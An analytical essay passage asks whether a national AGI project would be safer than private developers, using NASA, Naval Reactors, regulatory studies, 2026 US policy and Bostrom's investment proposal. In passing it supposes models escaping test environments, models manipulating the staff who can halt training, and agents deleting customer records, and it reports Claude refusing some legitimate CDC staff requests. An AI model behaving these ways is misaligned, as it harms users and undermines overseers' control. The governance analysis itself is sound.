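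In a teleconference on the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying because of the cold. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the officials who made the final decision never learned that the company had first recommended in writing not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have gone ahead had they known all the facts.

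The commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office within months, but much of the safety staff still depended on funding from the programmes they oversaw. Government auditors criticised this in 1990. A review team in 1999 again found that the safety organisation was not independent enough, and in 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body the power to stop any launch. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch, and another seven people died. Foam had struck earlier shuttles too, and managers had got used to it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the funding problem identified in 1990 persisted "to this day".

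Challenger seems to me the most relevant of these cases to a national AI project. It shows how a government can create its own deadline by promising too much, even if no competitor is close. AI developers could also get used to small failures. If models kept breaking out of test environments without doing serious damage, the people in charge might come to see escapes as routine. NASA's engineers could at least measure how deeply the gas had eaten into an O-ring, while AI developers have no equivalent measurement.

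### Why the Navy did better

The best evidence for government control comes from Naval Reactors, the organisation that has run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion since 1948. By 2003 it had put reactors in 210 ships, and its reactors had run for a combined 5,400 years without a reactor accident. After the Columbia space shuttle disaster, NASA and Congress studied Naval Reactors as a model.

NASA (2003) gives several reasons for this record. Naval Reactors is responsible for its plants from design to maintenance, so it can't blame another agency for a fault. It uses conservative technical requirements and audits whether people meet them. Operators train for over a year before they qualify. A programme manager can make a critical decision only if the managers responsible for each technical area involved agree. If nobody disagrees, managers are expected to encourage objections. Staff also study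 other organisations' disasters, and in May 2003 NASA's team sat in on a Naval Reactors training session about Challenger.

Naval Reactors makes its engineers and managers personally responsible for safety rather than having a separate safety office. Like the AEC, it both delivers the reactors and judges whether they are safe. But it is somewhat independent of the commanders who want ships at sea. It belongs jointly to the Navy and the Department of Energy, and its founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, ran it for 34 years, far longer than most officials who might have wanted to hurry him stayed in their posts.

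The Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, separates the two roles more formally. The Navy set it up after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. In a transcript published by the Department of Energy, a speaker discussing the lessons of Columbia says that programme managers should need permission from an independent technical authority to waive a requirement, and that this kind of check had worked well in the Navy.

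The Navy's record is impressive, but it does not prove that the Navy was safer than private industry. By 2003, American commercial plants had operated for a little under 3,000 reactor-years with one major accident, at Three Mile Island. At that rate, the Navy would have had about 1.8 major accidents on average in 5,400 reactor-years, with about a one in six chance of having none. Naval reactors are also much smaller than commercial ones, so the technology is not quite the same.

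State ownership alone can't explain the good record either, because other state reactor programmes did worse. In 1961, an experimental US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. The same year, the reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight of the crew died of radiation sickness within weeks. The Soviet navy had rushed K-19 into service to catch up with American missile submarines.

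The table compares the conditions under which these programmes worked.

| Programme | Main reason to hurry | What it kept secret | Who could refuse on safety grounds | Who bore the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford and Mayak | Arms race | Nearly everything, including harm to the public | Only people inside the weapons programme | Almost nobody for decades |
| AEC civilian licensing | Wish to see the industry grow | Some unfavourable findings | The commission that promoted the industry | The agency, which Congress abolished |
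| Space shuttle | Promised number of flights | Little from the public, but warnings did not reach senior managers | Managers responsible for launching | Managers and the agency, after a public inquiry |
| Naval Reactors | Cold War demand for ships | Much of the technology | Each technical manager whose agreement was needed | Named individuals |

Neither secrecy nor a deadline set by rivalry was enough to cause a bad safety record, because the Navy had Soviet rivals and kept its reactor designs secret too. However, the Navy's secrecy did not hide the danger from crews, who lived close to the reactors, or the consequences from commanders, who would have known if a submarine was lost. The clearest difference is that several technically competent people in the Navy could each stop a decision, and would be blamed if they let a bad one through. This explanation is plausible but not established,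 because there are only a few programmes to compare and all of them are famous for their successes or failures.

An AI project could copy the Navy's rules on agreement, dissent and personal responsibility, but the Navy's technical standards would be much harder to copy. Naval Reactors had used 27 plant designs by 2003 and applied what it learned from each to the next. It knew what a safe reactor should do and could test whether a reactor did it. AI developers train new models every few months and, as earlier sections explained, have no settled way to tell whether a model is safe, so a manager with a veto would not reliably know when to use it.

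### Public and private facilities under the same law

Famous cases can mislead, so it helps to look at thousands of ordinary ones. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares how public agencies and private firms complied with two American environmental laws. The Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants (11% publicly owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% publicly owned) from 2000 to 2011. The Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities (89% publicly owned) from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people.

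They chose power plants, hospitals and water utilities because public and private ones do much the same job. They used statistical models to estimate the effect of ownership, accounting for factors such as the facility's size and past violations, the income and racial make-up of the surrounding county, and differences between states and years.

| Outcome | Public compared with private facilities | Statistically significant? |
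|---|---|---|
| Breaking any clean air requirement during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Being a high-priority violator of clean air rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on water properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Punishment for a clean air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for a clean air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
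| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. About 5% of the power plants and hospitals were high-priority violators in a typical year, so a 20% increase means roughly one more violator for every hundred facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean air comparison to every type of facility that reports to the federal government, public ones still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They think this is because the wider group was so varied. Public facilities may also differ from private ones in ways the researchers could not measure, such as the age of their equipment.

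The study makes it hard to argue that public ownership raises standards by itself. The largest difference was in testing and reporting, and managers almost entirely control whether a utility takes its samples on time. They have less control over whether it meets health limits, which it may break because its river is dirty.

Konisky and Teodoro offer two explanations. A private firm can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager may have to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. Public agencies also have less to fear from the regulator because they rarely face closure, they have political allies, and a fine takes money from the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal battles over a dam that conflicted with environmental law, then got Congress to exempt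 the dam.

The first explanation probably matters less for AI, because a government that thought AGI was vital could find the money for safety if it wanted to. Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, which have much tighter budgets. The second explanation applies more strongly to AI. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy for breaking environmental rules. A regulator would have at least as much trouble closing its country's only AGI project, whereas if there were five private developers, it could close one and leave the other four running.

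Private ownership is not necessarily the answer. Konisky warned that privatisation can bring other problems, such as a loss of accountability, and said that governments could instead give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply (*Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Indiana University, 2015).

### Reactors sold into a competitive market

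Konisky and Teodoro compare owners but do not show what happens when competition increases. American nuclear power is a test of that. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, but the new owners had to sell at market prices, and critics feared they would cut spending on safety.

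Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales. She used difference-in-differences, which compares how much the sold reactors changed with how much the unsold ones changed over the same period. A new national rule that made every reactor safer, for instance, would affect both groups and so would not count as an effect of the sales. She examined fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, workers' exposure to radiation, and unplanned power changes that signalled a malfunction. All four fell at the sold plants relative to the others, even though the sold plants were also generating more electricity. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

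Her finding has not held up very well. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods used to study the unplanned power changes. They found a much smaller effect, which stopped being statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. The increase in generation is better supported, since *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) reproduced it. A cautious reading is that exposing these plants to the market did not make them noticeably more dangerous, and may have made them somewhat safer.

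That still counts against the view that competition always lowers standards, and it contrasts with the New York garages. The difference is probably that leniency wins a garage customers, while nobody pays extra for electricity from a carelessly run reactor, and an owner loses a great deal of money when a reactor has to shut down. Hausman thinks the new owners improved their maintenance to avoid those losses. Under the old system, a utility lost less from a shutdown because it could recover its costs through regulated prices.

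AI companies are somewhere in between, because their customers punish unreliable models but reward early releases. Competition may therefore improve the kinds of safety that customers notice, but do little for other kinds or make them worse.

Hausman's explanation also depends on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might profit more from running a faulty reactor than from stopping to repair it. She adds that a company is not liable for the full cost of a nuclear disaster, so its own interests will never make it careful enough, and that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs. She also couldn't measure whether the risk of a catastrophe changed, because none occurred. A country developing AI could likewise have few minor incidents for years and still run a serious risk of a major one.

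The utilities that sold the reactors were mostly private, so the study provides little evidence about state ownership. It does suggest that a government could get good safety from competing private owners if it had the power to close them down and the knowledge to use that power well. The NRC has much more of both than any AI regulator has today.

### The danger of changing hands

Safety could depend on how a government takes over AI development as well as whether it does. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes a study of American airlines and railways and the British nuclear industry. The researchers found that deregulation caused no widespread safety lapses in any of them, but identified the transition as a source of risk.

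NASA went through two such transitions. On 1 January 1986, four weeks before Challenger's last flight, it moved all the contractors' staff at the Johnson Space Center to a single company. In some important areas, a significant fraction of them chose not to move. NASA did not expect the workforce to be back at full strength until the summer, but it kept to its flight schedule. In 1996, it began handing most shuttle operations to one contractor and gave up tens of thousands of government inspections. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over managing the contract. The Columbia board concluded that the changes of the mid-1990s had made NASA's safety system weaker and more complex.

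Merging several AI companies into a national project would be far more disruptive. Some researchers would refuse to work for the government, others would fail to get security clearance, and those who stayed would have to learn one another's models and tools. If the government waited until AGI looked close, it would lose experienced safety staff when it most needed them. A merger several years earlier would do less damage but would be harder to justify politically.

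## What would hold a government's AI project to its safety standards?

The government can inspect, fine or shut down a company that neglects safety. If it runs the AI project itself, most of the people who could stop the project would work for the officials who want it to succeed. Congress, judges, outside experts and the project's own staff might still restrain those officials, but their job would be much easier if the government wanted to be careful. The US government's conduct in 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of whether it would.

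### Speed as official policy

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump scrapped his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the order as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI. Scrapping it removed less protection than that description suggests, because the order never required companies to run any particular test.

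In a January 2026 memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told senior staff that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend, but Hegseth did not define the word and may partly have meant agreement between offices.

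He also wanted troops to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" included testing, evaluation and certification. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying "we are blowing up these barriers" about such obstacles.

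Hegseth was writing about using AI, not building AGI. Companies would already have tested the models, and soldiers can die when useful software arrives two years late. A national project might also belong to a civilian department. But the military would be an obvious candidate to run or fund it, and its leaders have listed safety testing as an obstacle.

### A supplier that refused

Anthropic's dispute with the same department suggests how officials might treat objections from inside a national project. The company had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024 and had passed an 18-month vetting process for top-secret work. In autumn 2025 the department told it to drop every limit on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic gave up all but two, the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable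 enough for such weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do.

Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for companies that might expose the government to spying or sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

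The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential. The threat to use the Defense Production Act matters more for nationalisation, because Ackerman would use that law to take over AI companies, and here the government considered using it to remove a company's safety limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was applying the label. Hegseth used two laws, and two courts have reached opposite conclusions about them. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

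In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who was in the majority, had worried at an earlier hearing that the model was "still unpredictable". Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the label "a spectacular overreach by the government".

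On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court will probably agree to, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

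The government has a reasonable case on the principle. Voters can remove the officials who direct the military but not the managers of a company, and Anthropic itself says that operational decisions belong to the armed forces. But the department was free to buy from someone else, as Lin agreed. Instead, it tried to stop every defence contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even on non-military work. An engineer who objected to something in a national project would have far less protection than a company with lawyers, other customers and billions of dollars.

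### Restraints on companies

The same administration has also taken cautious steps. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary testing framework. White House officials reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August, according to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026).

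Under the framework, companies may submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before they release it to the public. Because the period ends with public release, a model that a company uses only for its own research could escape testing. The threshold for testing is classified, so outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

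The June order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice.

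On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

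Officials are evidently willing to interfere with a release, but each of these measures restrains a private company. The government punished Anthropic in March for restricting its models, then restricted two of them itself in June. Both actions make sense if officials mainly want to make these decisions themselves. A national project would give them full control, and the 2026 measures would do little to restrain them. The Commerce Department is unlikely to use export controls against a project the president supports.

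### The Regulation Sacrifice

Officials who take safety seriously may still conclude that their country must put speed first. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the reasoning that every month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. If two countries reason this way, each abandons its rules because it expects the other to, which creates a race to the bottom between governments. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the ban, which never became law, warned that the country would otherwise lose to China.

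Abiri finds three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice and rejects them all. The first is that speed produces a lasting lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation badly. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The third is that a country without safeguards is more secure if it is ahead. Abiri argues that such a country would give its enemies tools for propaganda and biological weapons, and would eventually deploy AGI that nobody could control.

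The argument about short leads is the least convincing. Once AI can do most AI research, a small lead might grow quickly, and Amodei suggested in January 2025 that the United States and its allies could turn a temporary lead over China into a lasting one this way. A narrow gap can also make governments more anxious to hurry, as it does in the race models. Whether a rule slows development depends on what it requires, since a compulsory eight-week test takes eight weeks however well lawmakers write it. Abiri's argument about security is stronger, because a country gains nothing by finishing first if it loses control of its own AI.

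Private companies can see a proposal to deregulate them and argue about it in public, but a national project could abandon its internal rules without a vote in Congress. Its director might only have to sign a waiver, and if the rules were secret, nobody outside the project would know.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features that could make a national project safer, but takes no position on whether there should be one. The proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper does not give the number of interviews, the experts' names or the questions, so readers cannot tell how widely experts support each proposal.

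The table lists the features and how each might fare if China were close behind. The paper does not rank them, and the right-hand column is a rough judgement based mainly on how much each would slow the project.

| Feature | What it would require | Prospects in a close race |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical staff report dangerous abilities regularly, after large increases in computing power, and whenever they find one | Good, although leaders could ignore the reports |
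| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can halt training, and longer halts need more senior approval | Good for hours or days, poor for months |
| Board oversight | Independent technical experts must approve each stage of development | Depends on the law and on who can dismiss them |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks compliance and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Good, but with pressure to lower the estimates |
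| Geopolitics division | Analysts separate from the developers track rival countries and plan for crises | Good, but with pressure to shade the findings |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with treaties | Very good |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do and how far they may speed up the work | Poor |

A single project could apply the same threshold for halting development across the country, because no domestic competitor could exploit a delay. Any worker could halt training by going to a designated colleague, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota similarly lets any production-line worker stop the line. Keeping training halted could require a written justification within an hour and, if the threat looked credible, a report to the board within several more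 hours. A saboteur could abuse the power to halt training, but would soon have to persuade someone senior to keep it halted.

The board would cause longer delays. The technical staff would have to present a safety case before training began, after the first stage of training, before the project used a model internally and before a model gained access to new systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it. Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models far more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects that following the rules would delay AGI, and thinks the project should accept the delay.

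A government that thought China was a few months behind might not accept it. The paper acknowledges that fear of being overtaken could lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe when tests were inconclusive, and that the same fear could influence a board whose only job was to judge technical safety.

A law would give the project's board some protection, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the project's board its powers. Without binding powers, it might end up like the board that monitors American nuclear weapons sites, whose recommendations the Department of Energy can reject. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a closer model, since its five commissioners make binding rules. But in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said it was without cause. A president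 who can replace the board's members could get around its rules without waiving them.

The geopolitics division could affect how well all the other features work. Several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. If analysts can show that China is two years behind, the board can pause development for six months without losing the lead. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep these analysts apart from the developers, so that nobody could exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. But the president and military leaders may also want a particular answer, and separating the offices would not protect the analysts from their pressure.

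The verification project is the most likely to survive because it does not slow AI development. It could work outside the secret project and cooperate with other countries. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways of monitoring nuclear explosions while still competing over the weapons.

Limits on automated research would be the hardest to keep. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours checking it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a firm limit on how much internal models may speed up the work. A rival without one could overtake the project within weeks, so even a cautious board would face enormous pressure to raise the limit.

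### Losing the outside experts

Most of these features depend on people inside the project. Today, some of the best-informed critics of an AI company work for its competitors. When Anthropic challenged the Pentagon, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They understood the technology, and their support was more credible because their employers stood to gain if Anthropic lost business. After a merger they would probably all work for the government, and criticising it would put their jobs and security clearances at risk.

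Independent safety researchers could partly replace them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. These researchers would have far more power on the board than they have now, but they would no longer be outsiders, and few people could take their place. The paper cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

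Staff who saw something dangerous could try to report it. American law protects government contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but it is hard to prove that a model is a specific danger before it has done any harm. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely. The paper also suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise. Inspectors general can demand records, and they report to Congress. Their findings at the Department of Defense become public within 60 days, except for anything that might endanger national security, which for a secret AI project could include nearly everything of interest.

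Customers would lose their influence too. A bank can leave an AI company whose agents delete its records, but it could not switch to another frontier developer if the government ran the only one. The loss may matter less for safety, because customers mostly complain about what affects them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some requests from its staff, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Customers may also push companies to weaken safeguards, and a project without customers would not face that pressure.

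Losing the outside experts therefore looks like the greater harm. A government could avoid much of it by keeping at least two separate developers, or by giving a few independent groups a legal right to inspect the project and publish their conclusions. It would have to grant that right before the project began, while it still needed Congress's money and the companies' cooperation.

### Rivals inside one project

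Teams within a national project might also race one another. In his memorandum, Hegseth ranked competition above centralised planning and said that small teams should compete to speed up the military's use of AI. His AI office tracks and ranks many of its projects by speed and impact, and reports on them monthly. Decisions about which systems to fund or drop depend mainly on how much people use them and how much they help with missions.

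If a national project worked this way, a team that tested its model for eight weeks could fall behind one that tested for two, and then lose its chips and staff. The government would have replaced the race between companies with a similar one between departments. The rivalry would probably be milder, since each team would share in the project's success and no one would go bankrupt. But teams would still have reasons to compete, because researchers care about credit and promotion and managers care about budgets.

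The director of a government project has more power than a regulator to change what competitors compete for. The project could give every model the same testing period, let a separate group do the testing, and promote people who found faults in another team's work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate team for each approach to safety research, because nobody knows which will succeed, and would let teams merge if one approach looked especially promising.

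The American nuclear weapons programme has had two competing design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, since 1952, and each now assesses the other's warheads. An AI project could copy this arrangement and keep some of the expert criticism that companies now give one another. However, both laboratories depend on the same department for their money, and neither can tell the public much about what it finds.

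## How is open foreign investment supposed to weaken the race?

The leaders of a national project would be under most pressure to weaken its safeguards when they thought a hostile country was about to overtake them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting rival powers buy shares in the companies that build AGI, to make both sides less afraid of losing. A country that owned part of the winning company would lose less by coming second, so it would have less reason to cut corners on safety to catch up, or to attack the leader's data centres.

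Open global investment (OGI) is fairly close to the present arrangement. When Bostrom wrote the paper, in mid-2025, people in many countries could already buy shares in Meta and in Google's parent company, Alphabet, though small groups of owners control both. He therefore presents the model partly as a reason not to nationalise AI, since nationalisation would move the world further from it. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom says he isn't very strongly convinced of OGI, and that he set it out so people could compare it with other proposals.

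### A listed company that rivals may own

Bostrom's most detailed example is an American company he calls AGI Corp. Its shares trade on a stock exchange, and the buyers range from private savers to sovereign wealth funds, which invest for governments. A single foreign country could own shares up to some high limit, such as 20% of the company. Bostrom would encourage even strategic rivals of the United States to buy shares.

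The shares need not carry equal votes. In his illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000, and all three give their owners part of the profits. Anyone could buy class A shares. The company might sell class B and C shares only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and might reserve class C for its founders and other key parties.

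These rules could separate money from control almost completely. Suppose AGI Corp has 99 class A shares for every class C share, all paying the same dividend, and China buys a fifth of the company entirely in class A shares. China would receive 20% of the dividends but cast less than 2% of the votes. The United States could then bargain by offering voting shares to countries that accept common safety rules. But dividends without votes may do little to reassure a government that mainly fears what the Americans will do with AGI.

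The country where AGI Corp is based, which Bostrom calls the host, would set the safety standards for models, not the foreign shareholders. The host could stop work on more advanced models until AGI Corp met those standards, and could vet staff to keep out spies. Other countries could regulate the AI products used on their own territory.

A dangerous model would therefore need approval from both the company and the host government, whereas officials running a national project would need only their own. This looks like an advantage over nationalisation, but it depends on the government's willingness to refuse. In 2026 the American government held back models it thought dangerous, but it also punished a company for limiting how the military could use a model.

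Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI began to improve very rapidly. He compares the situation to a military campaign, which depends on the judgement of commanders in the field rather than on regulatory codes. He would then want the company and the government to work much more closely. They might hold regular meetings with a special task force, station officials inside the company or, at the extreme, form a public-private partnership. By that stage OGI would look a lot like soft nationalisation with foreign shareholders, who would have good reason to wonder whether the company was still independent.

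### One company or several

The model comes in two versions. In OGI-1, a single company builds AGI, and governments help it get far ahead. They might give it subsidies and tax breaks, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, or let it buy them without enforcing antitrust law. The United States could also require a licence to develop AGI and issue only one. In OGI-N, several companies compete and none gets this help.

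Bostrom leaves open whether AGI will be much like other technologies or might escape human control. In the first case, he expects competition to bring faster progress and better value for customers. In the second, he thinks the leading company needs to be able to pause while its researchers test more safeguards, which is hard with less careful companies close behind.

| Arrangement | Do companies in the leading country still race each other? | What does a rival country receive if the leader succeeds? |
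|---|---|---|
| National project | No | Whatever the winning government chooses to share |
| OGI-N | Yes | Dividends and some votes in several companies |
| OGI-1 | No | Dividends and some votes in one company |

OGI-N and nationalisation therefore deal with different parts of the problem. OGI-N might ease the race between countries but would leave the companies racing. Bostrom recommends OGI to people who favour nationalisation as a way to avoid a race to the bottom, but OGI-N would do little for them if they are worried about OpenAI and Anthropic pushing each other to move faster.

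Shareholders could soften the rivalry between companies a little. Bostrom suggests that investors who worry about one company becoming a monopoly could spread their money across all the plausible winners. An investor with equal stakes in five companies has no reason to want one to rush past the others. Many large investors already hold shares this way. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which are asset managers, together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies that make up the S&P 500. But founders and employees usually have most of their wealth in one company, and they decide when to release a model.

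OGI-1 addresses both races, but it needs nearly as much government power as a national project, because someone has to pick the winner and shut down or absorb every other company. AGI Corp would then have no domestic competitor to expose its mistakes, which was one of the main objections to a single national project. Foreign governments might also doubt that they really had a share in the company if Washington had just used chip restrictions to cripple their own companies.

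### Why a shareholder might race less

If AGI Corp succeeded, countries that owned shares would get richer along with the United States. Their shareholder votes would also give them some say over how the company developed AGI and what it sold. Bostrom thinks this offers rivals an alternative to "resentment and overt hostility" and might make them somewhat less willing to take part in a risky race.

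He also relies on powerful individuals. If ministers, generals and business families had put their own savings into AGI Corp, they would lose money if their government sabotaged it, so they might argue against sabotage. Multinational companies similarly bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build something expensive in a country with unreliable courts. But a mine or an oil terminal doesn't threaten the local government's survival. A Chinese official who owned shares in an American AGI company and defended it might be accused of treason.

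Bostrom thinks shares could reassure officials even if AGI might make the world so rich that nobody needed them, a possibility he takes seriously. If the winners owned 1,000 galaxies, he writes, one slightly generous person could give away 0.1% and leave everybody else with more than they could use. But officials might not find this prospect realistic enough to comfort them in the tense years beforehand, whereas a shareholding is a definite claim, and its owners can watch its price rise. He also points out that some people want to rank above others, and no amount of wealth can satisfy everyone who wants to come first.

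Shares could also discourage sabotage. Suppose AGI Corp is worth $3 trillion and China owns 20% of it, or $600 billion. An attack that halved the company's value would cost China $300 billion. China could avoid the loss by selling its shares first, but it would struggle to sell so many unnoticed, and a sudden sale might alert the Americans. A large stake is therefore a better deterrent than a small one. It still might not be enough, because a government that thought American AGI threatened its survival might accept a $300 billion loss.

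Bostrom says the foreign participation he describes is at present "certainly not enough to make U.S. rivals abandon their own AGI efforts", though it might make those efforts slightly smaller or less urgent. Rivals would continue mainly for military reasons. The host government may refuse to sell its best AI abroad, and rivals who expect this will want their own, even if they have invested heavily in AGI Corp and trust the United States to respect their property. Bostrom defends open investment by arguing that rivals would have even stronger reasons to build their own AI if the United States ran a Manhattan Project for AGI or kept the company's shares in a few private hands.

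He describes two situations in which a rival might give up its own project. In the first, it is overwhelmingly clear that racing carries an extremely high risk of catastrophe. In the second, an American company is so far ahead that competing would be futile and would only use up time that researchers needed to make AGI safe. In either case, a rival would have good reasons to hold back even without shares. With shares, it would lose less by holding back, which could matter to an undecided government.

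### What a stake does to the safety level

Bostrom supports his claim about investors by citing the race model he published with Armstrong and Shulman, but he doesn't add shareholders to it. Extending the model slightly to include them gives some idea of how much they might help. The figures that follow are illustrative.

In the original model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its rival's enmity, L/e. At any higher level, the runner-up would rather take the risks needed to overtake than accept defeat. Suppose the runner-up now owns a stake that returns a share f of the winner's payoff, which the model sets at 1. If the leader's AI succeeds, the runner-up gets 1 − e + f instead of 1 − e. It accepts defeat if

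s(1 − e + f) ≥ s − L, which simplifies to s ≤ L/(e − f).

So a stake works like a reduction in enmity. With a lead of 1/3 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.33 without a stake. A 20% stake raises it to 0.42, which cuts the chance of a disaster from 67% to 58%. If the rival expects to receive only half of what it is owed, the same stake raises the safety level to only 0.37.

This improvement is useful but not large. In the earlier example, the safety level fell from 0.42 to 0.33 when five firms with an enmity of 0.4 and an average lead merged into two projects with an enmity of 1. A 20% stake that the rival fully trusted would only bring it back to 0.42.

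The same stake does more when the two sides are less hostile. The table shows the safety level for a lead of 1/3.

| Enmity | No stake | 20% stake, rival expects half | 20% stake, rival expects all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |

A fully trusted stake raises safety by a quarter at an enmity of 1 and by half at 0.6. The effect is therefore larger between countries on better terms, which are more likely to let each other invest but have less need to.

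These figures assume that shareholders receive a share of everything the winner gains, but dividends don't include military advantage. A foreign owner of a fifth of AGI Corp would get no share of America's new cyberweapons and would be no safer from them. If half the value of winning is military, a 20% stake returns only 10% of the winner's payoff. The safety level is then 0.37 if the rival expects to receive all its dividends, and 0.35 if it expects to receive half.

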